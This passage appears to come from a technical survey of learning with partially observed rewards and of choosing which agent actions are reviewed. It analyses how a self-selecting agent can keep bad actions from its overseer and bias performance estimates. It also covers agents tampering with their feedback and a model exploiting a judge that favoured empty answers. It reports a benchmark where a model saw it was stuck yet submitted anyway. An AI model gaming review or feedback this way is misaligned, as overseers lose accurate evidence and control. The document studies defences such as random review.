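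In the exploration episodes described earlier, the agent's incentive to seek out an unseen reward is an upper estimate of the chance of seeing it. After $n$ failed attempts at a state-action pair, this estimate is

$$1 - e^{-\beta/n},$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. With $\beta = 5$, the estimate is 63% after five failures, about 5% after 100 and 0.5% after 1,000. The agent gradually stops looking for a reward that nobody will ever show it, but it doesn't give up after a few failures on a monitor that works only occasionally.

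Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound on learning time for monitored MDPs. With high probability, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value at all but a number of steps of order

$$\frac{|S||A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the maximum episode length and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. A monitor that shows rewards 5% of the time makes the bound 20 times larger than one that always works. They show in a simpler bandit problem that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable. The bound doesn't predict actual learning times, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone is ten billion. In the experiments, they tuned the algorithm's settings by hand for each environment.

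One test used a grid called Bottleneck, with gold worth 0.1, treasure worth 1, a snake worth −10 and some cells whose rewards the agent could never see. A button controlled the monitor, which in the harder version showed rewards only 5% of the time when on. Monitored MBIE-EB learned the minimax-optimal policy in both versions, averaged over 30 runs. The baseline kept visiting the hidden cells because its random starting estimates for them never changed. Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic starting estimates would let the baseline find the right policy eventually. The test also favors pessimism because the hidden rewards were −10.

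The new algorithm did significantly better on 43 of the 48 benchmarks from the earlier study and about equally well on the other five. When the agent already knew how the 5% monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps to find the minimax-optimal policy. An overseer can therefore speed up learning by telling the agent when supervision is available.

### Generalising to places nobody monitors

All of these methods use tables with a separate entry for every state, so they can't infer an unseen reward from rewards in similar states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) replaces the tables with neural networks. One network, trained only on rewards the agent has seen, predicts the environment reward. Another estimates the value of each action from those predictions.

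In the test, a robot waters eight plants on a 10×10 grid, a problem with more than $10^{18}$ states. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for watering the floor. When it could ask to see each reward, losing 0.2 each time it asked, the version with a reward model soon stopped asking and did better than versions that ignored unseen rewards or counted them as 0.

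The paper reports that the agent constantly asked to see the reward when unseen rewards were counted as 0, and asked only when watering when they were ignored. The labels are probably swapped, because the results on the 3×3 grid were the reverse. If unseen rewards count as 0, asking while watering a dry plant appears to gain 0.8 and asking on a step with no reward loses 0.2, so the agent should ask only when watering.

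In a second test, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room and could not request them in the right half. This problem is formally unsolvable because the definition allows any reward in an unseen state, so the robot's observations cannot rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still earned nearly as much on the right as on the left. The plants looked alike and the same rewards applied in both halves, so what the network learned on the left also worked on the right.

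The same assumption can also be wrong. In a third test, the unmonitored half contained cacti, and watering one gave a reward of −1. The network's input distinguished cacti from plants, but the robot watered both about equally often. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization.

To make the robot more cautious, the method trains 500 reward models from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and different for new ones. Each update draws $N$ of the models at random and improves the policy's average result under the $k$ least favourable of them. A smaller $k$ makes the robot more cautious.

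They tested this in a garden where the robot saw rewards for plants and cacti in the monitored half and encountered new kinds of plant only in the unmonitored half. The table gives waterings per episode, averaged over 30 runs. The figures in the cautious columns are the reported ratios multiplied by the single model's figures.

| Plant | Single reward model | 5 worst of 10 | Worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
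| Familiar, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.26 | 4.23 |
| Familiar, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.79 |
| New type that the single model watered most | 4.01 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The cautious robots watered this new type about a fifth as often and still looked after the familiar plants. Almost all of the reduction came from this type, because the single model watered the other new types at most 0.1 times per episode. The single model's figure of 4.01 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Going from five models to one made little difference.

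The results show that the robot holds back when it is unsure, but not that holding back was the right choice. Some new plants may need water, and a cautious robot that never sees the reward for watering them can't find out. The published version (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) keeps the same main conclusions and adds a formal definition of overgeneralization.

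## Spending a fixed number of labels with a learned reward model

The plant-watering robot described earlier had more than $10^{18}$ possible states, too many for an expert to label one by one. Language models have the same problem because most prompts arrive only once. In such cases the agent needs a reward model that generalises to unlabelled situations, as the robot's neural network did.

With a reward model, each label improves reward estimates in many situations. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of five features, labels have noise of variance 1, and the labelled situations cover all feature directions evenly. Then 500 labels are enough to estimate the reward of any feature vector of length 1 with a standard error of $\sqrt{5/500} = 0.1$. This error doesn't depend on the number of states, but the five features must be the right ones.

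An agent with a reward model can usually request reward labels for any situation it can simulate or generate, not only for the action it is taking. Only the final policy then matters, so with a fixed label budget the remaining problem is choosing which situations to label.

In molecular design, finding the reward of one candidate can take a demanding simulation or a laboratory experiment. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces these rewards with a neural network's predictions and uses active learning to keep the network accurate as the agent's designs change. The paper reports that this makes training orders of magnitude faster.

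### When the most uncertain reward is irrelevant

The simplest criterion is to label whatever the reward model is least sure about, but this can waste labels on rewards that don't affect which route is best. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has four steps to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one leads to the apple and the other to the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

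The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of one label. The robot's beliefs about the four rewards are independent with equal means, and each label has noise of variance 0.25.

| Food labelled | Variance of its reward before | Variance after | Variance of the difference between routes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 9 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Pear | 4 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Apple | 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Corn | 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

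A robot that spends its two labels on the most uncertain rewards asks about the cherry and the pear, and then has to pick a route blindly. If it asks about the apple and the corn instead, it gains about 0.50 per trip over a blind choice, close to the 0.56 it would gain from knowing both rewards exactly. The cherry is another form of unavoidable action, so its label has no value of information, however uncertain its reward is.

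Another criterion, expected policy divergence, picks the label expected to change the current policy the most. It would skip the cherry and the pear. But a large change in policy can bring little change in reward. If two long routes always earn within 0.01 of each other, one label can switch the agent from one to the other, changing every step it takes for almost no gain. The method also has to recompute the policy for each possible answer to each possible question, so Lindner and colleagues could not run it on their larger problems.

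### Information-directed reward learning, step by step

Lindner and colleagues' method, IDRL, asks which label would best separate the policies that could still be optimal. It works as follows.

1. **Start with a belief about rewards.** In the exact version this is a Gaussian process.
2. **Build a set of candidate policies.** Repeated Thompson sampling from the belief gives the agent a set of policies that are plausibly optimal.
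3. **Pick the two candidates that are hardest to compare.** These are the pair whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. **Pick the question that says most about that difference.** The candidates for a question can be single states, clips of behaviour or comparisons between clips.
5. **Ask the expert and update the belief.** The agent may also rebuild its set of candidate policies.
6. **Stop when the budget runs out**, and train a final policy on the average of the reward belief.

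The mathematics of steps 3 and 4 is short. Let $f_\pi$ be a vector that lists how often policy $\pi$ is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The return of the policy is then $f_\pi \cdot r$, where $r$ is the vector of rewards. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the agent's belief about $r$, the variance of the difference between two policies is

$$(f_1 - f_2)^\top\, \Sigma\, (f_1 - f_2).$$

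Step 3 finds the pair for which this is largest, and step 4 finds the label that makes it smallest. In the fruit example, $f_1 - f_2$ is 1 for the apple, −1 for the corn and 0 for the cherry and the pear, so the irrelevant foods contribute nothing.

Lindner and colleagues decide against choosing the label that reveals most about which policy is best, because the agent would have to track a probability for every possible policy. It would also use labels to distinguish policies with nearly equal returns, where a mistake hardly matters.

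They tested the method with simulated experts. In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the expert rated clips of its movement. The table shows the regret of the final policy after 20 labels for two robot bodies.

| How the agent chose its labels | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most uncertain reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best reward seen | 12.0 | 17.5 |
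| IDRL, new candidates after every label | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates built 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates built twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, candidates built once, at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing the most uncertain reward did no better than choosing at random. IDRL did much better, even though its reward model was not always more accurate overall. IDRL's first queries were about clips near the starting position, and its later queries covered other regions as the policy learned to travel.

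IDRL's advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulator, it did slightly better than the method that only reduces reward uncertainty. A version with neural networks learned eight standard movement tasks from 1,400 comparisons. On average it learned faster than random choice, but it did worse on some tasks, including one with a running robot called HalfCheetah. It also took about 80 hours of computing per run instead of 20. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward model trained this way may transfer badly to a new environment, because it has learned only what the original task needed.

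### Which rewards matter when most stay unlabelled

Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, study how to choose labels without a reward model. The agent has a fixed record of states, actions and next states, with no rewards. It may choose $B$ states to label, then sets every other reward to zero and runs Q-learning on the result. Setting unseen rewards to zero failed on the small monitored grids described earlier, so the choice of states has to compensate.

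They used ten problems. Six are small, including a tree, a cliff walk and a pair of rooms joined by a narrow passage, and the other four are simplified Atari games. Budgets ranged from 10% to 90% of the distinct states. Results for the small problems are averages over 100 runs, and those for the games over 10. The rules that need no training were:

- **uniform**, which picks states at random;
- **visitation**, which favours states that appear often in the record;
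- **guided**, which starts like visitation and gradually shifts to the states that lead into the most valuable state found so far.

Visitation and guided sampling also had "on-policy" versions, which recompute the visit frequencies for the agent's latest policy after each label. The table gives average returns with 30% of states labelled. The second column shows the return from the best possible set of labelled states of that size.

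| Problem | Best set | Guided | Visitation | On-policy visitation | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Tree | 17.7 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 |
| Cliff walk | −84 | −370 | −463 | −93 | −1,275 |
| Two rooms | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

No rule was best in every problem. On the cliff walk, following the agent's current policy came close to the best set of labels, and random choice did very badly. In the two rooms, random choice was the best rule by a wide margin, because the passage between the rooms is rare in the recorded data and the other rules missed it. Guided sampling tended to do well once the budget was large enough for the agent's value estimates to be reliable, which held in 80% of the problems.

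Chaudhari and colleagues also tried learning which states to label, using an evaluator that reports the true return of any policy. Trying every set of 25 states out of 50 would take about $10^{14}$ evaluations. Repeatedly adding the state that raises the return most takes 950 evaluations, and the result came close to the best set. An evolutionary search with a small number of evaluations did about as well as guided sampling, which needs none. But an overseer who could measure the true return of hundreds of policies would already have a rich source of feedback. The chosen sets did still work on records collected by other policies, so the evaluations might be worth doing once for a problem that recurs.

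The best sets put the goal and other states along the best path first. Where actions had random effects, they included nearby states that help the agent return to the path. They also labelled traps early, because an unlabelled trap counts as zero, which gives the agent no reason to avoid it. A reward model would change this last priority if it could recognise the other traps from one labelled example.

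### Asking for help when progress stalls

A different approach is to query only when the agent stops improving. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call their version SPARQ. The robot queries an expert if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps, provided it has budget left and a cooling-off period has passed since its last query. The expert supplies an action rather than a reward, and the robot carries it out in place of its own, as in the spam game with deferral.

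In the test, a simulated robot arm had to grasp a cube placed at random on a table. Each method trained for 50,000 steps.

| Rule | Final success | Queries per success | Share of budget used | Return after query costs of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never query | 61% | 0 | 0% | 91.1 |
| Query at every step | 100% | 1.33 | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| Query at random | 100% | 0.63 | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 0.66 | 13.2% | 192.4 |

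Asking for help clearly mattered, but choosing when to ask did not. Random querying matched SPARQ's success with slightly fewer questions, and with this penalty per question, the robot that always asked had the highest return. Muraleedharan and Anamika say that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random querying, and that random querying did well because the task was simple.

The table supports that explanation. The robot that asked at every step needed only 1.33 queries per success, so an attempt lasted little more than one step and left almost no choice about when to ask. Even that robot used only about a quarter of its budget. The experiment therefore did not test how well the rule rations scarce queries, which is its purpose.

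### Choosing which language-model outputs to label

Language models usually learn from comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers the first response with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta r})$, where $\Delta r$ is its reward minus the second's. Some methods fit a reward model to these choices and train the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

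The largest reported saving is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). Its method trained a nine-billion-parameter language model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the performance of ordinary training on 200,000. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which response in a pair would win. The method sends the judge the pair on which the predictions vary most.

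This measure distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a true tie. If half the networks give the first response a 90% chance and half give it 10%, a label will show which half is right. If they all give it 50%, the label will be random. When asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the model produced one pair with the same answer twice, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment", and another with different answers, "positive" and "Neutral." Labeling the first pair would teach nothing.

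The tenfold saving comes from more than choosing which pairs to label, because the full method also updates both models after every 64 comparisons and adds a small correction that stops performance from collapsing. Asghari and colleagues show that the full method does better than a version with these updates but random pairs, but they don't state how much of the saving comes from choosing the pairs. Their projection of a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

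In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) test the effect of pair choice alone. For each prompt, 30 language models supply candidate responses, and each selection rule chooses one pair for a judge to label. The table shows the improvement over the starting model under each rule. The first column gives the average improvement across four tests of a language model trained with DPO, and the second gives the improvement in the score of a reward model trained on the same data. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise.

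| Rule for choosing the pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that are each likely to be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large model against a small one, with no label | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The first two active rules come from the theory of bandits with comparisons, and both produced worse language models than random choice did. An agent searching for the best response ends up comparing two strong answers, and the difference between them is a weak training signal. Rules that selected pairs with a large gap between the answers did far better, beating random choice with 60,000 labels while using only 5,000 to 10,000.

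The last row complicates this result. Its rule assumes that a large model's answer is better than a small model's, which requires no labels, and it gave the highest language-model score. Much of the language-model gain from large gaps must therefore come from which responses the model trains on, and little from the judge's labels. The reward-model column is better evidence that labels matter, because the label-free rule did worst there. Random choice was also more competitive under two other training algorithms when it had plenty of labels.

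### Should labels go to close calls or clear ones?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give nearly the opposite advice. Their goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair. The agent keeps a confidence interval for each reward difference, and a comparison is settled once its interval excludes zero, however wide it is. The rule labels the pair with the largest value of

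$$\text{interval half-width} - |\text{estimated difference}|.$$

A pair with an estimated difference of 2 and a half-width of 1.5 scores −0.5, so it needs no more labels. A pair with an estimated difference of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.5 scores 0.4, so the agent should label it first, even though its interval is narrower.

Zhao and Jun prove how many labels this can save. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated comparisons, one with a small reward difference $\varepsilon$ and the rest with a difference of 1. A rule that shrinks the widest interval needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. With 100 comparisons and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first rule needs about 10,000 labels and theirs needs about 200.

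The two recommendations conflict mainly because the goals differ. When the reward difference is 0.1, the better response wins only 52.5% of comparisons, and establishing which is better at two standard errors would take about 1,600 labels of that pair. Choosing the worse response would lower the reward by only 0.1, so a bandit agent with a stopping width would not keep labeling such a pair. According to Zhao and Jun, it is an open question how the reward model's accuracy affects the final language model. On the other side, *ActiveDPO* (2025) objects that pairs with large predicted gaps become less useful to label as labels accumulate, because the reward model already predicts those comparisons correctly.

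A simpler case is finding the best of several trained language models with few labels. Only labels that separate the models are useful, so a prompt that every model answers identically isn't worth labelling. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) picks the prompts whose labels carry the most information about which model is best. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) does the same for a stream of prompts, where the agent must decide whether to label each one as it arrives. Both follow the logic of IDRL, with models in place of candidate policies.

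### Where choosing gained nothing

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared choosing pairs at random with an active rule while a language model trained on its own latest responses. The rule first picks the prompts on which the model's output is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. They used models with up to seven billion parameters, several automatic judges and, in the main comparisons, three runs per setting. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version.

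Actively choosing which pairs to label gave no consistent advantage over choosing them at random. On a harmlessness task with one strong judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 61% of the time with either method. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it won 85% of the time with random pairs and 66% with actively chosen ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to provide most of the available information.

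They also object to the time spent choosing, since each round of labelling and training took 181 seconds instead of 9. That matters when labels come from software. If a specialist had to read every pair, three extra minutes of computing per round would add little to the bill, and the main objection would be the lack of any gain. The result covers one active rule and fairly small models, so other rules could still help. Software supplied the labels in all three of these training experiments, so none of them measures how much of a human expert's time a good rule would save.

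### Noisy, late and outdated labels

Random errors make each label less informative. If a judge picks the wrong response 20% of the time regardless of the pair, a small preference shrinks to 60% of its size in the data, and the agent needs about $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many labels to detect it. *ActiveDPO* predicts that different active methods will perform about equally on very noisy data. Noise can also distort the choice of questions, because an agent that asks wherever answers are unpredictable will keep returning to questions on which experts disagree. Choosing questions on which reward models disagree helps avoid this, since that disagreement fades as labels accumulate.

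When labels arrive late, the agent must choose its next questions using outdated beliefs. The corridor test indirectly measures an extreme case. In a Gaussian process, the variance left after a label depends on the question and not on the answer, so an agent that builds its candidate policies only once could choose all 20 questions before receiving any answers. This agent's regret in the table, 7.6 and 12, is therefore what IDRL should achieve if every label arrived at the end. That is three to five times the regret when labels arrive promptly, though still below the 11.8 and 15 of random choice. Asghari and colleagues likewise note that ordinary training improves when the model is refitted more often during labelling.

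The third problem is that as the policy improves, it moves into situations the labels didn't cover. This is why following the current policy worked much better than following the old record on the cliff walk. With an automatic judge, the drift can be severe. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the average response from a two-billion-parameter model shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70% because the judge wrongly favored empty answers.

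Active choice also helped most in this case. Across three runs with that model and judge, random pairs lowered the model's accuracy on general tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while actively chosen pairs left it unchanged. The drop with random pairs varied greatly between runs. The benefit of active choice mostly disappeared with more robust models.

Labels can also become less useful when the model changes for other reasons. *ActiveDPO* trained two models, which had first been fine-tuned on different data, on each of three sets of labels. One set produced the best version of one model and the worst version of the other. Labels bought to suit the current model may therefore be less useful for the next one.

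## Who decides which actions are reviewed: the agent or the overseer

In most of the methods so far, the agent or its learning algorithm chooses which rewards to observe. In training from human feedback, people usually make that choice. Kazemipour and colleagues describe the reward in this setting as either always or never visible, depending on whether a human provides guidance.

Who decides which actions are reviewed matters because the overseer uses reviews both to teach the agent and to judge how well it is doing. An agent that chooses which of its actions are reviewed also chooses the evidence the overseer uses to judge it.

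### What each side knows

The value of observing a reward depends on the agent's beliefs and future actions, and the overseer usually sees neither. Krueger and colleagues note that an agent can use statistical links between rewards, and its knowledge of where actions lead, to query the actions most relevant to its policy.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, is unsure about 300 of them, and people have time to review 500. An overseer who picks at random will review about 15 of the 300, while an agent that can ask for reviews can have all 300 checked with 200 reviews left. Tucker and colleagues conjecture that methods that can't request oversight in particular states miss a lot in areas such as healthcare and self-driving cars.

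The argument for letting the overseer choose which actions to review is that the agent's judgement may be wrong. An agent that is confidently mistaken about some kind of action will never ask about it. If the overseer chooses, it needs a complete record of the agent's actions, but it doesn't need to trust the agent's uncertainty or motives.

Agent-chosen review also relies on unseen rewards counting towards the return, since otherwise the agent has no reason to look for its mistakes. They count by definition in the formal problem, but in a real training run nobody has the unseen rewards, so the agent's incentive to seek review depends on how the designer treats steps without a label.

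### Three rules for unseen rewards

The designer can count an unseen reward as zero, drop the step from training, or replace the reward with a model's prediction. These rules led to very different behaviour in the small monitored grids described earlier, and a short calculation explains why.

Let $m$ be the reward the agent expects from an action and $c$ the cost of asking for a review. If unseen rewards count as zero, the agent's training reward is $m - c$ when it asks and 0 when it doesn't, so it learns to ask exactly when $m > c$. With $c = 0.2$, it asks about an action worth 0.9 and gains 0.7, but it doesn't ask about an action worth 0.1 or one worth −10. So the overseer sees only actions the agent expects to be good, even if the agent has no notion of deceiving anyone. When no action is worth more than $c$, training also gives the agent no reason to prefer a harmless action to a disastrous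 one.

Counting an unseen reward as zero is arbitrary. If the designer counts it as $u$ instead, the agent asks when $m - c > u$. With rewards between −1 and 1, $c = 0.2$ and $u = -1$, the agent asks about every action worth more than −0.8, which is nearly all of them. A low $u$ removes most of the agent's selection of which actions are reviewed, but it can produce far more requests than people can answer.

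Dropping steps whose reward is unseen has a similar effect. A Q-learner that skips updates on these steps never changes its estimate for acting without asking, so it compares $m - c$ with the starting value the designer chose. If that value is low, the agent asks at every step, as the agents that Parisi and colleagues tested did. If the value is high, the agent never asks and never discovers that the value was wrong.

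If a model fills in the unseen rewards and its predictions are correct, asking to see the reward lowers the agent's training reward by exactly $c$, however good or bad the action is. The agent therefore gains nothing by showing its good actions, and apart from this cost, a bad action lowers its training reward by the same amount whether or not the reward is observed. Of the three rules, only this one reproduces the return in the definition. But it doesn't make the agent ask, for the same reason that Q-learning never queries, so a separate rule has to decide when to query.

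The reward model's predictions also depend on which actions people have reviewed. Suppose an agent writes summaries and checks half of them against their sources. Checked summaries are worth 0.9 and unchecked ones 0.5, but the reward model can't tell them apart. If people review both kinds equally, the model predicts 0.7 for every summary. If the agent requests reviews only of checked summaries, the model predicts 0.9 for all of them, so the agent gets a training reward of 0.9 even when it skips the check. The cautious method of Mohammedalamen and Bowling wouldn't help, because it relies on disagreement between reward models, and models trained on these labels would all predict about 0.9.

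| Rule for an unseen reward | When the agent learns to ask | If the overseer picks steps at random |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | When it expects a reward above $c$ | Better actions still score higher, but the differences shrink |
| Drop the step | When the expected reward minus $c$ is above its starting estimate | The remaining steps are a fair sample |
| Fill it in with a model | Only if a separate rule makes it ask | The model learns from a fair sample |

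Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on a fixed record of past behaviour in which only some steps have reward labels. They give every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, set to zero. In simulated walking, navigation and object-handling tasks, this often worked better than learning a reward model.

Giving every unlabelled step a reward of zero provably adds no bias when the labelled steps are a uniformly random part of the record. If 5% of each kind of action has a label, an action worth 0.9 has an average training reward of 0.045 and one worth 0.6 has 0.03, so their order is correct. The order can change when the labelled share varies between actions. If half the actions worth 0.6 have labels but only a fifth of those worth 0.9 do, the averages are 0.30 and 0.18, and the worse action looks better.

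Yu and colleagues describe two other favourable cases. The first is when the unlabelled behaviour is poor, so a reward of zero is nearly the right label. The second is long tasks, where the error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's length, while the bias from false zeros grows only in proportion to it, so a large amount of unlabelled data can be worth including. None of their agents choose which steps get labels, but an agent that does choose has an incentive to make the labelled share of steps vary with the reward.

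### What self-selected reviews tell the overseer

Suppose the agent has a limit of 500 reviews instead of a price, and unseen rewards count as zero. Each reviewed action adds its reward to the agent's score, so the agent shows the 500 actions it expects to do best. If these average 0.9 and the other 9,500 average 0.6, the true mean is

$$\frac{500 \times 0.9 + 9{,}500 \times 0.6}{10{,}000} = 0.615.$$

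An overseer who averages the reviews gets 0.9, which is 0.285 too high. The estimate also looks precise, since its standard error is only about 0.004 if the reviewed rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the overseer doesn't know how the agent chose, the overseer can conclude only that the true mean is between 0.045 and 0.995.

Reviews requested for good reasons also produce a biased sample. If an agent requests reviews of its 500 hardest cases, these might average 0.4 while the rest average 0.8. The true mean is 0.78, so the reviewed cases make the agent look much worse than it is. These reviews may be excellent for learning, but their average doesn't measure the agent's overall performance.

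### Reviewing at random

An overseer can avoid this bias by reviewing each action with the same probability $p$, decided by a random draw that the agent can't predict. The earlier argument for random querying applies with the roles reversed, since the overseer now needs protection from the agent's choices. Inverse-probability weighting, used earlier against an adversary, gives an unbiased estimate of the mean reward over $T$ actions. Its variance is

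$$\frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{\overline{r^2}}{T},$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared reward. For small $p$, the variance grows as $1/p$.

If the rewards in the example are exactly 0.9 and 0.6, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.027 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.062 at $p = 0.01$. Dividing the total reward by the number of actions reviewed, rather than the expected number, reduces the standard deviation at $p = 0.05$ to about 0.003, because the rewards differ so little. Even when every reward is 0 or 1, ten random reviews have a typical error of about 0.15. In the example, those ten reviews would give a better estimate of the agent's average performance than 500 reviews that the agent chose itself.

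Random review can also discourage bad actions. Suppose an automatic score rewards every action, and a certain bad action, such as skipping a safety check, raises the score by $g$. If the overseer reviews the action with probability $p$ and then subtracts a penalty $F$, the agent gains $g - pF$ on average. The bad action doesn't pay if

$$F > \frac{g}{p}.$$

With $g = 0.1$ and $p = 0.05$, the penalty must be above 2. If the agent alone decides which actions people review, it can leave out every bad one. The probability of review is then zero, so no penalty is large enough.

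Reviewers can also make mistakes. If they recognise a bad action with probability $d$ and wrongly penalise a good one with probability $e$, the condition becomes $F > g/(p(d-e))$. With $d = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, the minimum penalty in the example rises from 2 to about 2.9, and good actions now receive a small penalty on average. If training limits penalties to 1, the overseer has to review more actions instead, about 14% of them in this example.

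The condition applies to an agent that already knows its average gain, but a learning agent has to experience the penalty to find out about it. With a review probability of $p = 0.01$, it takes the bad action about 100 times on average before its first review, and training reinforces the action until then.

Random review often misses rare problems. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, reviewing a random 5% of them has about a 60% chance of missing all 10.

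### When an action can change its own review

These calculations assume that the agent can't influence a review once it takes place. The convergence result for monitored MDPs also required a truthful monitor. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In its model, a corruption function can change the supervisor's feedback before the agent receives it, and the agent's actions can affect this function.

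No method works against every kind of corruption. If something replaces all feedback with a constant, for example, the agent learns nothing. Uesato and colleagues therefore study corruption that adds the same amount to every score given in a particular state.

Suppose an agent can either do its task, which the supervisor scores at 1, or take an action that deserves 0 but adds 5 to the next score. If the agent learns from scores of its own actions, it receives 1 for the task and 5 for the other action, so it learns to prefer the wrong one.

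In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and submits the other to the supervisor for scoring. The extra 5 depends on the action carried out, so if the policy picks each action half the time, the extra 5 is present half the time whichever action is scored. The average score is then $1 + 2.5 = 3.5$ for the task and $0 + 2.5 = 2.5$ for the other action, so the agent learns to do the task.

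The same cancellation appears in the general proof. Let $a$ be the action taken, $k$ the action scored, $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's honest score and $b$ the amount added by corruption. The average training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + b)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

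The last term is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. The product splits this way only because $b$ depends on $a$, and $a$ and $k$ are independent.

In experiments in a simulated 3D environment, standard agents learned to tamper with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still performed the task well. The supervisor didn't have to recognise tampering to prevent it. Scoring every proposed action before the agent carries it out would also stop an action from influencing its own score, but someone would have to be available at every step. Decoupled approval lets the supervisor score the queries later.

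The proof no longer holds if an action raises the score only for actions of its own kind, because the increase then doesn't cancel. The supervisor must also judge actions that nobody took, including their long-term consequences. Under these conditions, the supervisor reviews a random draw from the agent's policy, so neither side can pick the actions that suit it.

### Do language-model agents ask when it would help?

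The case for letting agents choose which actions are reviewed depends on agents recognising when they need help. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can do this. Both concern questions the agent asks before it commits to an answer, so they are closer to deferral than to grading.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in 300 software and database tasks, leaving three to five gaps in each. The agent could question a simulated human, which returned the missing information if the question addressed one of the gaps. The table gives results for the database tasks. A pass means the agent succeeded within three attempts.

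| Model | Pass rate with all information | Pass rate when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the software tasks, no model passed more than 9.4% when it had to ask for missing information, and none asked about more than 36% of the gaps. The pass rates somewhat exaggerate this weakness, because an agent can pass only if it gets every missing answer. For example, an agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four only 14% of the time.

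The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude often did. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Another test supports letting the agent ask. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read only the task description. Most gaps became apparent only during the work, so an overseer reading the request in advance would probably miss them too.

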